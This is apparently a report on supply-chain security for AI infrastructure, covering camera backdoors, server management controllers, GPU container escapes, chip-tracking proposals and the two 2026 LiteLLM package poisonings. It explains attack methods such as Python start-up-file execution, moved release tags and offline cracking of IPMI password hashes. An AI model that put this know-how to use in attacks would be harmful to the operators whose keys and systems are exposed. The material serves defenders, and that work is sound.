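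Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, saw a spike in attempts to exploit internet-connected cameras in Israel, several Gulf states, Lebanon and Cyprus, beginning on 28 February 2026. The attempts targeted only Hikvision and Dahua cameras and came from servers and commercial VPN connections that Check Point links to several Iranian groups. Infosecurity Magazine's *Surge in Attacks on Surveillance Cameras Linked to Iranian Hackers* reported that they fit an Iranian doctrine of using compromised cameras to help plan military operations. The attackers tried the 2017 Hikvision login bypass, among other flaws. Both manufacturers had long since issued patches, according to Security Affairs' *Iran-linked hackers target IP cameras across Israel and Gulf states*.

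Check Point counted attempts, not the cameras that attackers got into. But The Hacker News (2026) reported that in March 2026, nine years after Hikvision published a fix, CISA added the login bypass to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. Outsiders could use the bypass whether a developer left it there by mistake or someone planted it.

### Testing a device before purchase

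With one sample unit, mostly free tools, and someone who knows how to use them, a buyer can repeat much of what these researchers did.

The tester starts by obtaining the firmware. Some makers publish it. Kaspersky considered buying an Alldocube tablet but found that the company's firmware was publicly available. If the maker doesn't publish it, the tester can capture an update as it downloads or read the memory chip directly. Standard tools unpack the image into ordinary files unless the maker has encrypted it, in which case the tester has to ask for a readable copy.

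Inspectors can look for lists of accounts and password hashes, private keys, the addresses of outside servers, and programs that start automatically. If a component is open source, comparing it with the original can show what someone has added. Kaspersky caught Keenadu by noticing that one function in a standard library differed from the public Android version. Searching for keys and accounts leaves a large gap, though, because it misses bypasses that don't rely on a stored secret. Hikvision's was a few lines of logic, and someone had to read the login code to notice it.

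For the next test, the tester puts the device on its own network with a single controlled route to the internet and records every address the device looks up or contacts. The recording should cover restarts, idle periods and a firmware update. It shows where the traffic goes, but encryption usually hides the contents. It also doesn't reveal weaknesses that an attacker could exploit by connecting to the device from outside, so the tester should scan the device for open services from a computer on the same network and request its web pages without logging in.

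How each test would have fared against the cases above is partly a matter of judgement:

| Case | Searching the firmware | Recording traffic | Scanning from the same network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenadu | Yes, by comparison with public Android code | Perhaps one odd lookup | No |
| Wansview web server | Yes, by name and version | No | Yes, it announces itself |
| Hikvision login bypass | Only if a person reads the login code | No | Only with the right request |
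| Xiongmai login command | Yes, with effort | No | An unexplained open port |
| Unitree tunnel | Yes, in the start-up programs | Yes, it starts with the robot | Probably not |

Keenadu is the hardest case for the traffic test. Its server sends no modules until two and a half months after the backdoor first becomes active, so a week of recording would catch at most a check-in. Several of the server names also closely resemble addresses that Google and Facebook use. Some Alldocube owners did notice strange lookups, so the test may still work. The backdoor also stays inactive if the tablet is set to Chinese in a Chinese time zone, or has no Google app store. A tester should therefore use the language, time zone and apps that the device will have in service, and keep a sample running for months after the purchase.

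Even a thorough test covers only one unit with one version of the firmware, and white-label brands can change what is inside a product without changing its model number. The hypothetical transport authority should keep one of its 400 cameras on a test bench and try every update there first. Pesce recommends that operators assume they do not know what a device contains and put it on a separate network that accepts no connections from outside. This would have kept strangers away from the Wansview web server, but a Xiongmai recorder connects out to the maker's cloud and lets visitors in that way, so that connection needs blocking too.

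### Bans by country and tests by component

Governments have mostly preferred to exclude suppliers. Section 889 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying video surveillance equipment from Hikvision and Dahua for security purposes. Since 2020 it has also barred them from doing business with contractors that use the equipment. It restricts federal grants too, which affects cities that buy cameras with federal money. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio and electronic devices before they are sold in the United States, stopped approving new equipment from the companies on its national-security list in November 2022, though it left Hikvision and Dahua some room to seek approval for other uses. That month the British government told its departments to stop installing cameras at sensitive sites if the maker is subject to China's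 National Intelligence Law. Australia's defence department began removing Chinese cameras in 2023.

Supporters of these bans worry about who can give the supplier orders. Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work, so supporters think a company's good intentions offer little protection. They see little more in a clean inspection, because the supplier can change a camera's firmware afterwards. They therefore want buyers to refuse the risk before purchase. The companies reject the premise. Huawei, for example, maintains that it has never placed a backdoor in its products and never will, and that it will not let anyone else do so.

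People who test devices see the country of origin as a poor guide to what is inside. Pesce advises judging a product by its contents rather than its brand. The flaw in the Wansview camera, for example, came from a shared base that other brands also use. SEC Consult argued that the US ban on Hikvision and Dahua should also cover their competitor Xiongmai, whose devices helped knock much of the internet offline in 2016 after the Mirai malware took them over. Finite State sells firmware analysis, and SEC Consult used its post to promote a similar product, so both had a commercial reason to stress what tests can find, but their findings are specific enough for others to check.

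Enforcing restrictions on listed companies takes the same knowledge of components that testing does. Section 889 also covers products in which a listed company's equipment is a substantial or essential component. A camera from an approved brand can therefore break the rule if it contains a chip from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei, which is on the list. The buyer will not learn that from the label. In October 2025 the FCC voted to extend its own restrictions to new devices that contain certain parts from listed companies.

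Supporters of bans are right that, if a camera takes updates straight from its maker, no test result covers the next version. That argument is much weaker if the operator blocks the camera's outside connections, examines each update and installs it by hand. Some risk remains, since an intruder on the internal network can still use an old flaw, and researchers have shown that cameras can carry data across an air gap. A ban does nothing about Flock's outdated software, or about the 53 known vulnerabilities in the factory firmware of the Swedish camera that Lithuania tested. If the transport authority has to replace its cameras to comply with a ban, it should test the replacements too.

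## Servers, AI chips and their firmware

The buyer of a GPU server usually chooses its operating system, but the operating system can't inspect everything that runs on the machine. The most powerful part it can't inspect is the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the server's motherboard with its own processor and firmware.

### The management controller

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff manage a server remotely. They can log in over the network even when the server is switched off, and can turn it on or off, see its screen, replace its firmware and install a new operating system. An intruder who takes over the BMC can do the same. Security software on the server is unlikely to detect this, because it runs in the operating system and the BMC works at a lower level.

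Many server makers use MegaRAC, BMC firmware from AMI. In March 2025 the firmware security company Eclypsium disclosed that an attacker could get administrator access to it without a password. The attacker could forge part of a web request so that the request appeared to come from the server the BMC was attached to, and the BMC then skipped the login. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, has the maximum severity score of 10.0, according to Censys' *July 2 Advisory*.

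On 25 June 2025 CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities and gave US federal agencies until 16 July to fix the affected products or stop using them. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that it was the first BMC flaw on the list. The alert cites evidence of active exploitation but identifies no attackers or victims, so it doesn't show how widespread the attacks were. Eclypsium, which sells help with finding vulnerable BMCs, also warns that an intruder could force thousands of servers in a data centre to restart endlessly, though this is a scenario rather than a reported event.

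The BMC's firmware is in a memory chip separate from the server's disks, so malicious code there survives a reinstallation of the operating system, and even new disks, and can then attack the fresh system. ILObleed, an implant that researchers discovered in 2021, infected the management firmware of HP Enterprise servers and destroyed the data on their disks. If administrators reinstalled the system or swapped the disks, it started wiping again, according to Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware*. Four years earlier, HP had fixed the flaw that the attackers used, but nobody had installed the fix on the infected machines.

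Two studies from 2026 suggest that many BMCs are still easy to get into. In May, the Israeli security company Lava found 36,872 on the public internet, and 24,650 of them gave out a hash derived from a password without requiring a login, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login* (2026). There is no patch because the flaw is in the design of IPMI, an old protocol for managing servers. An attacker can test guesses against the hash on another computer, without the repeated failed logins that would raise an alarm.

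The password's length is then the main protection, and factory passwords are too short. Supermicro, a large server maker, prints a different password on each machine, but they all have 10 capital letters. That allows about 141 trillion combinations (26¹⁰), which eight GPUs could try in an estimated hour, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). Lava tested two servers at an American company that rents out GPU machines and recovered both passwords.

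In August, HD Moore of the network security company runZero presented 123 vulnerabilities in BMCs from eight vendors, most of them unpatched. Before this work, an attacker could get into about 12 per cent of the BMCs on internal networks without cracking a password. With the new flaws the figure is about a third, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*. One flaw lets an attacker log in as any user of OpenBMC, open-source firmware that Supermicro, Nvidia, Intel and Google use. Changing brands may not get rid of the flaw, as with camera chip kits.

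### GPU drivers, containers and shared servers

A GPU has its own firmware. Some is stored on the card, and on recent Nvidia data-centre GPUs the driver loads more each time it starts, so a driver update can also change the firmware. Part of the driver runs in the kernel, where a serious flaw can expose the whole machine. Nvidia publishes the source code for that part but supplies the GPU firmware only in compiled form.

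AI software often runs in containers, which keep programs apart but share one kernel. A container can't normally use the GPU, so the Nvidia Container Toolkit connects the GPU and the driver's files to each container as it starts. The toolkit needs administrator permissions on the server to do this, and it uses them while processing a container that a stranger may have built.

In 2025, the cloud security company Wiz found a serious flaw in Nvidia's container toolkit. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a three-line attack that lets a malicious container break out and take full control of the server. Nvidia's advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News, lists data theft and tampering among the possible results. The toolkit had a similar flaw in 2024, CVE-2024-0132. Nvidia's first fix was incomplete, which led to a second entry, CVE-2025-23359, in early 2025. An operator who patched promptly in 2024 therefore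 had to patch twice more within a year.

The danger is greatest on servers that several customers share. A cloud company may run their containers side by side, and an attacker can get in by signing up and submitting a hostile container. An attacker who takes control of the server can read the other customers' data and copy their models, even if those customers' software has no flaws. Giving each customer a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, adds another barrier.

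Renting a whole physical server avoids sharing a kernel, but firmware planted by one customer can remain when the next takes over the machine. Eclypsium demonstrated this with BMC firmware on a rented server in 2019. The research firm SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that compares the software on a rented GPU machine with versions known to be vulnerable, but it can check only the software that customers can see.

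The hypothetical transport authority does not share its two GPU servers with anyone, but its video-analysis model and its report-search tool may run on the same machine. A poisoned container for the search tool could exploit an outdated toolkit to reach the video model. The toolkit is installed on the server itself, so updating the containers does not update it, and a component list made only from the containers will miss it.

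### Allegations of hidden controls in AI chips

BMCs and container tools have documented flaws, but the evidence for deliberate hidden controls in AI chips is much weaker. At the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips, but it offered no code, circuit or network recording that anyone else could examine.

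Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denied that the company's chips contain any of these and argued that they never should. Nvidia said a built-in kill switch would be a permanent weakness that hostile actors could find and use. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia also rejected comparisons with features for finding a lost phone, because the owner controls those.

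The argument against secret controls is sound, and BMCs provide a newer example of the danger. Supermicro added a fixed password to stop its controllers leaking password hashes, and Moore found that the password itself gave attackers a way in. But the argument is about what a company should do, so it doesn't show that Nvidia's chips have no such controls. Nvidia has an interest in denying the claim, and outsiders can't easily check its denial without the firmware's source code. Neither side has settled the matter, but the burden of proof is on the accuser, and a buyer has no good reason to treat the H20 claim as established.

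The American plans for location checks are public. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of showing whether someone has diverted them to a country such as China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which allows several methods, including on-site inspections, and sets a one-year deadline. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

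The method that has attracted the most attention measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 200 kilometres away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The best accuracy is about 20 miles (Voltgrid News, *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs*, 2026), which is enough to tell most countries apart.

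The reply also has to come from the right chip, which a secret key stored on the chip is meant to prove. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access might extract the key, and proposes identifying each GPU by the small physical differences in its hardware instead. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, nevertheless judged this method more cost-effective than sending inspectors. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar, as one of the researchers told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

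The industry's position has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for verifying which chips they have and where. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

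Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December 2026 the bill received the last approval it needed to go into the annual defence package. Congress still had to pass the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

Fleet Intelligence reports location and identity, and its purpose is public, so it is not the hidden shutdown control that China alleged. But the affected cloud companies can't refuse it, so Nvidia's comparison with optional features that the owner controls no longer fits. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (Reason, 2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities secretly put tracking devices in some chip shipments. Those devices travel with the cargo and are not evidence of anything inside the chips.

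For most operators, future firmware updates are the more practical concern. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes adding location checks to existing chips through firmware. A chip without such a control today could get one later, so an operator who wants to know whether its chips have one has to watch firmware releases as well as the hardware.

### Checks an operator can make

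Firmware signatures are the most common protection. The maker signs each release with a private key, and the device is supposed to reject anything without a valid signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved the file. The operator still has to trust the maker's build pipeline, since the Keenadu backdoor in Android tablets carried genuine signatures. The operator also has to trust the code that checks signatures. The security company Binarly found flaws in Supermicro's BMCs that let an attacker install malicious firmware anyway, and presented two more in January 2026. An old release with a known flaw may also pass, unless the device blocks downgrades.

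Measured startup records what loaded instead of blocking it. As the server starts, each stage computes a hash of the next one before running it and sends the hash to a security chip called a trusted platform module (TPM). The TPM combines it with the value it already holds:

```
new value = SHA-256(old value followed by SHA-256 of next component)
```

Software can add to this startup record but can't set it to a chosen value without restarting the machine, so a malicious component that loads late can't erase the evidence that it loaded. The operator compares the final value with a reference value from a known good start. A difference means that something changed, which could be an attack or a routine update. If the server was already infected when the operator recorded the reference value, the two will match. The method also relies on the first piece of code to measure correctly, so the operator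 has to trust the makers of the processor and the board.

Remote attestation lets another computer do the comparison. That computer sends the server a random number, and the TPM signs it together with its recorded values, which stops an intruder from replaying an old report. GPUs can also prove their identity with a cryptographic key, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A valid report shows that a particular chip just signed these measurements, but a server with flawed software, such as a vulnerable container toolkit, could still pass. The operator has to trust the chip maker that issued the key and the computer that checks the report. The usual startup record covers the server's own firmware but not necessarily the BMC's, so a buyer should ask the vendor how to verify the BMC's firmware separately.

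A separate management network limits who can reach the firmware but does not verify it. The transport authority can connect the BMCs of its two servers to their own switch, let only a few administrators' computers connect, and replace the factory passwords. Moore recommends a dedicated port, because a BMC that shares a port with the server can reappear on the ordinary network after its settings reset. Moore also advises turning off IPMI and using the newer Redfish standard instead. That removes the password-hash problem but not every login flaw. The MegaRAC vulnerability, for example, was in a Redfish interface.

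Many BMCs accept commands from their own server without a password, so an intruder who controls the operating system can reach the BMC and, through it, the management network. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* warns that this mutual trust undermines network separation. The authority can turn off the channel between a server and its BMC if it doesn't need it, and set the switch to block connections between the two BMCs.

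## How attackers have poisoned open-source AI packages

A server's firmware comes from a few companies, but much of the AI software that runs on the server comes from public registries, where anyone can open an account and publish. Attackers have been getting malicious code into AI packages there since at least 2022. In 2026, attackers did this twice to the gateway library LiteLLM, and the project has published detailed reports on both attacks.

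### Four ways in

In the simplest attack, someone publishes a package whose name resembles a popular one and waits for developers to mistype or misguess the name. In January 2025 the security company Positive Technologies found two such packages on PyPI, deepseeek and deepseekai, which posed as tools for the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. They collected environment variables, settings where programs often store access keys.

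A developer can also type the right package name and still receive the wrong file. PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, distributed one of its dependencies, torchtriton, from its own server. In December 2022 somebody registered the same name on PyPI, and pip, Python's package installer, installed the PyPI copy instead. Anyone who used pip to install PyTorch's daily test version on Linux between 25 and 30 December got the malicious copy. When a program loaded it, it collected and sent out files, including SSH keys, which are used to log in to other machines. A person claiming to be the uploader called it security research and said they had deleted the data, but outsiders could not confirm the deletion.

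Another route is to steal a maintainer's login. In September 2025 the npm maintainer Josh Junon received an email telling him to renew his two-factor login. A link in the email led to a copy of npm's site, which captured his password and one-time code. According to Krebs on Security's *18 Popular Code Packages Hacked, Rigged to Steal Crypto* (2025), the attackers then added malicious code to at least 18 packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The code ran in web browsers and redirected cryptocurrency payments.

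A similar attack hit Ultralytics in December 2024. Its YOLO11 software detects objects in images, and a video-analysis vendor might build on it. TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware* reports that an intruder broke into the project's PyPI account and uploaded two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. The company removed them and released a clean version, but within days users reported two more infected ones.

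An attacker can also take over the build pipeline, either directly or through the outside tools that test and scan the code. A poisoned tool can use whatever access the pipeline gives it. The March attack on LiteLLM apparently began with a poisoned tool, and in October the attacker took over the pipeline directly.

### How a package runs code that nobody called

Python packages come in two forms. A source distribution has to be built on the user's machine, and the build can run a script the package's author wrote. A wheel is already built, so pip unpacks it without running anything inside. The malware in the poisoned LiteLLM wheels worked without an installation script, the obvious place to hide it.

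Attackers have also used Python's start-up routine. Each time Python starts, it reads any files ending in .pth in its package folder. These files tell Python where else to look for code, but Python also executes some of the lines in them. It then tries to load a module called sitecustomize, which administrators use for local settings. Both are documented features. A package that adds its own .pth file or sitecustomize module can run code whenever any Python program starts in that installation, even if no program uses the package.

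HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that the malware in 1.82.7, one of the two March versions of LiteLLM, ran when a program loaded the package's proxy module. The other, 1.82.8, had the same code plus a start-up file, so the malware ran whenever Python did. The October version relied on start-up files alone. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* points out that pip is itself a Python program, so an administrator who used it to check for the bad version set off the malware again.

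The contractor who built the hypothetical transport authority's report-search tool may never have chosen LiteLLM, because another package could have installed it as a dependency. If a nightly script used the same Python installation to copy the search index, each run would start the malware with the script's permissions.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM's build pipeline checked its code with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. On 19 March attackers who call themselves TeamPCP used one of Aqua's automated accounts to publish a poisoned Trivy release, according to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*. They also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build service. A tag labels one version of a project's code, but whoever controls the project can move the tag to different code, so a pipeline that requested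 an old version by its tag could receive the new malicious one.

LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff, wrote in *Security Townhall Updates* that the company's pipeline ran Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, in a place where it could reach credentials. The company believes that the attackers stole a publishing credential this way. This explanation is likely, but BoostSecurity found the clean version of Trivy in the LiteLLM build logs it sampled. The timing and the shared attacker support the link to Trivy, though the exact step at which the credential leaked is unsettled.

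According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), version 1.82.7 appeared on PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and the attackers seem to have uploaded it directly, bypassing the project's release process. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). The source code on GitHub stayed clean, so anyone who reviewed it there would have found nothing wrong. Customers who ran the official container image were safe because it fixed each dependency at a known version.

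The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud logins, database passwords and tokens for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It encrypted what it found and sent it to an address that looked like LiteLLM's own. If it could reach a Kubernetes cluster, it tried to start a highly privileged container on every machine in the cluster. It also installed a backdoor that kept checking for further programs to run, so deleting the package did not clean the computer.

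A mistake by the attackers exposed the LiteLLM malware. It started a second copy of Python, which read the same start-up file and started another. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts that Callum McMahon of FutureSearch, the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, noticed when his computer ran out of memory. McMahon used Anthropic's Claude to examine the package. Willison (2026) quotes the session, in which Claude downloaded a fresh copy of version 1.82.8 into an isolated container, confirmed the malicious file and suggested whom to contact at PyPI. More carefully written malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

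Accounts differ on how long the two versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, until PyPI quarantined the package, which stops anyone downloading it. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) similarly puts the quarantine at about 11:25, some 45 minutes after the first upload. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* gives "at least two hours", but that figure may run to a later event, such as deletion, which was a separate step from quarantine. Dholakia and Jaff report that the bad versions were gone by 16:00.

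The shorter figure is the better estimate of how long PyPI supplied the files. The longer window is safer for checking systems, because a cache or an internal mirror (an organisation's own store of packages) can keep supplying a file after PyPI has withdrawn it. LiteLLM advises reviewing every installation made up to 16:00.

Meanwhile, the attackers disrupted the response. FutureSearch recorded that by 13:03 the owner's account had closed the public GitHub discussion as "not planned" and hundreds of bots had flooded it with comments. It concluded that the attackers very likely controlled the author's account too.

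The security company Endor Labs linked the LiteLLM attack to a group called TeamPCP. Its researcher Kiran Raj told ITPro (*LiteLLM PyPI compromise*) that the servers and techniques matched the group's earlier attacks. Someone also changed a code repository's description to "teampcp owns BerriAI", naming the company behind LiteLLM, but this is weaker evidence because anyone with access could have written it. Google tracks the same group as UNC6780, according to the security company SOCRadar. Such labels connect attacks to one another but don't identify the people behind them.

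TeamPCP does not seem to have targeted AI in particular. Trend Micro describes a campaign that also hit the security scanners Trivy and Checkmarx KICS, and spread across PyPI, npm, Docker Hub, GitHub's build service and a store of code-editor extensions. According to Raj, the attackers chose these tools because they run where valuable credentials are likely to be. A gateway like LiteLLM fits the pattern because it holds a key for every model provider an organisation uses.

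Malware rarely gets a CVE number, but this campaign was an exception. SOCRadar notes that CISA added a related entry, CVE-2026-33634, to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 26 March. The malicious releases had appeared two days earlier, so the entry came too late for anyone relying on the list to prevent the theft.

The size of the theft became clearer in August, when the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153 GB archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) adds that another firm, CloudSEK, found nearly the same number of organisations. CloudSEK calls it the biggest supply-chain attack ever but stresses that exposure does not prove that anyone broke into these companies, as ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could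 be the biggest ever* reports. The ranking is doubtful because up to 18,000 customers installed the poisoned update of SolarWinds, a network-management product, in 2020, although the attackers exploited only a small fraction of them.

### LiteLLM, October 2026

After March, LiteLLM rebuilt its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists changes including signed container images, a private repository for releases, and Trusted Publishers, which lets the build pipeline prove its identity to PyPI without a stored password. Only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could approve a release. With these changes, a stolen PyPI password would no longer have been enough to publish a release.

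The next attack began with a different secret, the master key to the company's own installation of LiteLLM Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. On 27 May a member of the project mistakenly put a configuration file containing the key in a public GitHub repository. The team noticed quickly, overwrote the file and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key, and it stayed valid for more than four months.

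On 10 October an attacker used a leaked LiteLLM master key, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), which relays the account LiteLLM published on 23 October. The platform held a GitHub token that let its agents propose code changes. The token's permissions were unrestricted and it belonged to an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attacker could change every repository. Within minutes the attacker used the build system to steal two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those build runs.

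Eleven days later the attacker used those tokens to publish a release:

| Time (UTC), 21 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:08 to 11:08 | Attacker overrides branch protection, the rules that stop people changing important code without approval, and points the release pipeline at a look-alike repository |
| 11:39 | Pipeline publishes version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Pipeline publishes infected container images |
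| 11:53 | Attacker begins deleting the records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf of the security company Upwind reports the attack |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines version 1.107.0 |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker Hub images |

The look-alike repository belonged to an account called Berri-AI, which differs from the real BerriAI only by a hyphen. The attacker aimed the misleading name at a pipeline, or at anyone who might glance at its settings, and no user had to mistype anything. The official source code for 1.107.0 did not contain the malware.

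The office laptop should still have stopped the release. But earlier that week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule so that it could send out bug fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it. The published timeline doesn't show whether the attacker had been waiting for such an opening or was lucky.

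LiteLLM acknowledged that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. A user who checked the signature on a container image would have found it genuine. The build records named Berri-AI as the source, so a user could have spotted the problem by comparing the name letter by letter. Users had much less chance of noticing it than in March, when the release hadn't come from the official pipeline.

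Early reports, including Help Net Security's, gave a different cause. LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had found GitHub tokens in an internal server's logs, where responses from Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, sometimes included them. The company has since replaced that explanation with its 23 October account, which it declared authoritative, but left the earlier text online as a record of the investigation.

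The October malware targeted much of what the March malware had taken, plus browser passwords and cookies. It also looked for the login files of AI coding tools, including Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read the provider keys that a LiteLLM gateway keeps in its database. Researchers at the security firm Socket caution that the code reveals the attacker's targets but doesn't prove that every attempt worked. A second component checked a file on GitHub for the address of more code to run. The file was empty when Socket looked on the day of the attack, but the attacker could add an address later.

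Researchers at Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud keys about four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems. The attacker was looking for keys that gave access to the AI models Amazon hosts, an approach known as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI services at a victim's expense. In a few cases, the attacker then listed the victim's user accounts and access keys. An organisation that found the problem the next morning may therefore have been too late to stop the attacker from using its keys.

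Nobody has publicly linked the October attack to TeamPCP, and LiteLLM calls the attacker unknown. TeamPCP would be an obvious suspect because it had already profited from the project in March, but the October attack took a different route, and anyone who had seen the file could have used the leaked key.

### Other attacks in 2026 and the speed of detection

Between the two LiteLLM attacks, researchers at the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, all part of one campaign. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the Python package for using the French company Mistral's models. LiteLLM also sends requests to those models, but without that package, so on 11 May its maintainers could tell users that they were unaffected. An organisation's exposure that day could therefore have depended on which package it used to connect to Mistral's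 models.

Defenders responded faster to later attacks. On 8 October, a malicious release of Tensorlake, a package for building AI applications, was available for about 11 minutes before it was detected. On 17 November, PyPI quarantined malicious uploads of Microsoft's agent-framework, which developers use to build AI agents, one after 31 minutes and another after about 8.

It now often takes less time to find a malicious package than to remove it. TecnoAndroid reports that several security firms spotted the malicious LiteLLM 1.107.0 within six minutes of its publication. But it stayed on PyPI for an hour and 44 minutes, and some of the infected container images were available for more than two and a half hours. Firms that watch registries can warn their own customers straight away, but everyone else depends on PyPI, the project and the container registries to act.

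### Download counts and victims

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's figure of about 49,000 downloads for the October release and a press report that the attack hit "tens of thousands of users". The press report may simply have counted downloads as users. Download counts can overstate the harm, because a build pipeline can download the same package hundreds of times a day, security companies and mirrors download everything, and malware in an empty test container has nothing to steal. They can also understate it, because the registry counts a download once even if the package ends up in a container image that runs on a thousand machines.

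Socket puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 23 million a week, or roughly 2,300 a minute. At that rate, PyPI would have served some 237,000 copies while 1.107.0 was available, so about a fifth of downloads were of the poisoned version. The rest were presumably requests for particular older versions. The fraction is approximate because traffic varies through the day, but it suggests that most automated systems did not take the newest release. At the October rate, even an eight-minute window would have let through nearly 4,000 poisoned copies.

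TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* reports that nobody knows how many people downloaded the March versions of LiteLLM, but cites claims of up to 500,000. Trend Micro put LiteLLM's normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, or about 106,000 in 45 minutes for all versions together. Half a million downloads of the two new versions in that time would have required nearly five times the usual traffic, so the claim must be wrong or count something else.

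Figures from stolen data are better evidence of harm, but they also need careful interpretation. ITPro writes that the March attack potentially exposed 434,000 build pipelines, while SOCRadar describes the same number as files from pipelines, and one pipeline can produce many files. The 2,488 domains are names found in the archive, and one company may own several. None of these figures measures how many organisations lost something that an attacker then used.

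### Stolen credentials and altered models

In the cases above, attackers mostly stole credentials. The exceptions were the miner in Ultralytics and the diverted payments in the npm attack, which were also meant to make money. Investigators of the two LiteLLM attacks published lists of what the malware looked for, and researchers have seen stolen keys in use.

There is no comparable evidence that anyone has used a poisoned package to alter a trained model. Investigators reported no such tampering in any of these incidents, even though some attackers were well placed for it. Ultralytics makes models, and many people train models with PyTorch, but the Ultralytics attacker mined cryptocurrency and the PyTorch attacker copied files.

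In 2023, the security company Lasso found 1,681 exposed access tokens for accounts on Hugging Face, the main public store of AI models, as well as on GitHub. The tokens gave it access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Google and Microsoft, and 655 users' tokens had write as well as read permission. According to VentureBeat's *Hugging Face dodged a cyber-bullet with Lasso Security's help*, the researchers had full access to the repositories of the Llama 2, Bloom and Pythia models. They showed that an outsider could have replaced those models, but did not find that anyone had.

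The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. Stolen credentials can include the tokens used to publish models, and malicious files and hidden behaviour in models are a separate danger. Both LiteLLM attacks also left the attacker a way to send more code later, and code inside a gateway could read or rewrite every question and answer without changing the model's weights. Altered weights would also be harder to detect. The March malware was discovered because it crashed computers, but a model with altered weights could still answer most questions normally.

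## Controlling package updates and responding to a poisoned one

The poisoned AI packages of autumn 2026 were on PyPI and npm for between eight minutes and just under two hours. An operator who never installs a release on the day it appears would have avoided all of them. Much of package security consists of delaying installation and limiting the damage from any attack that outlasts the delay.

### Exact versions and file hashes

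Package managers normally install the newest release that fits, so an operator who wants the same software every time has to pin each dependency to an exact version. Users downloaded the two malicious LiteLLM versions of March more than 119,000 times, and PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimates from this that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations were unpinned.

PyPI also reports 2 hours 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, while LiteLLM estimates about 40 minutes. PyPI's figure is better because PyPI carried out the quarantine and the download count supports the longer time. Reaching 119,000 downloads in 40 minutes would require almost 3,000 a minute, but all versions of LiteLLM together average about 1,700.

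A version number is only a label, so a careful project also records the hash of each file (this one is invented):

```
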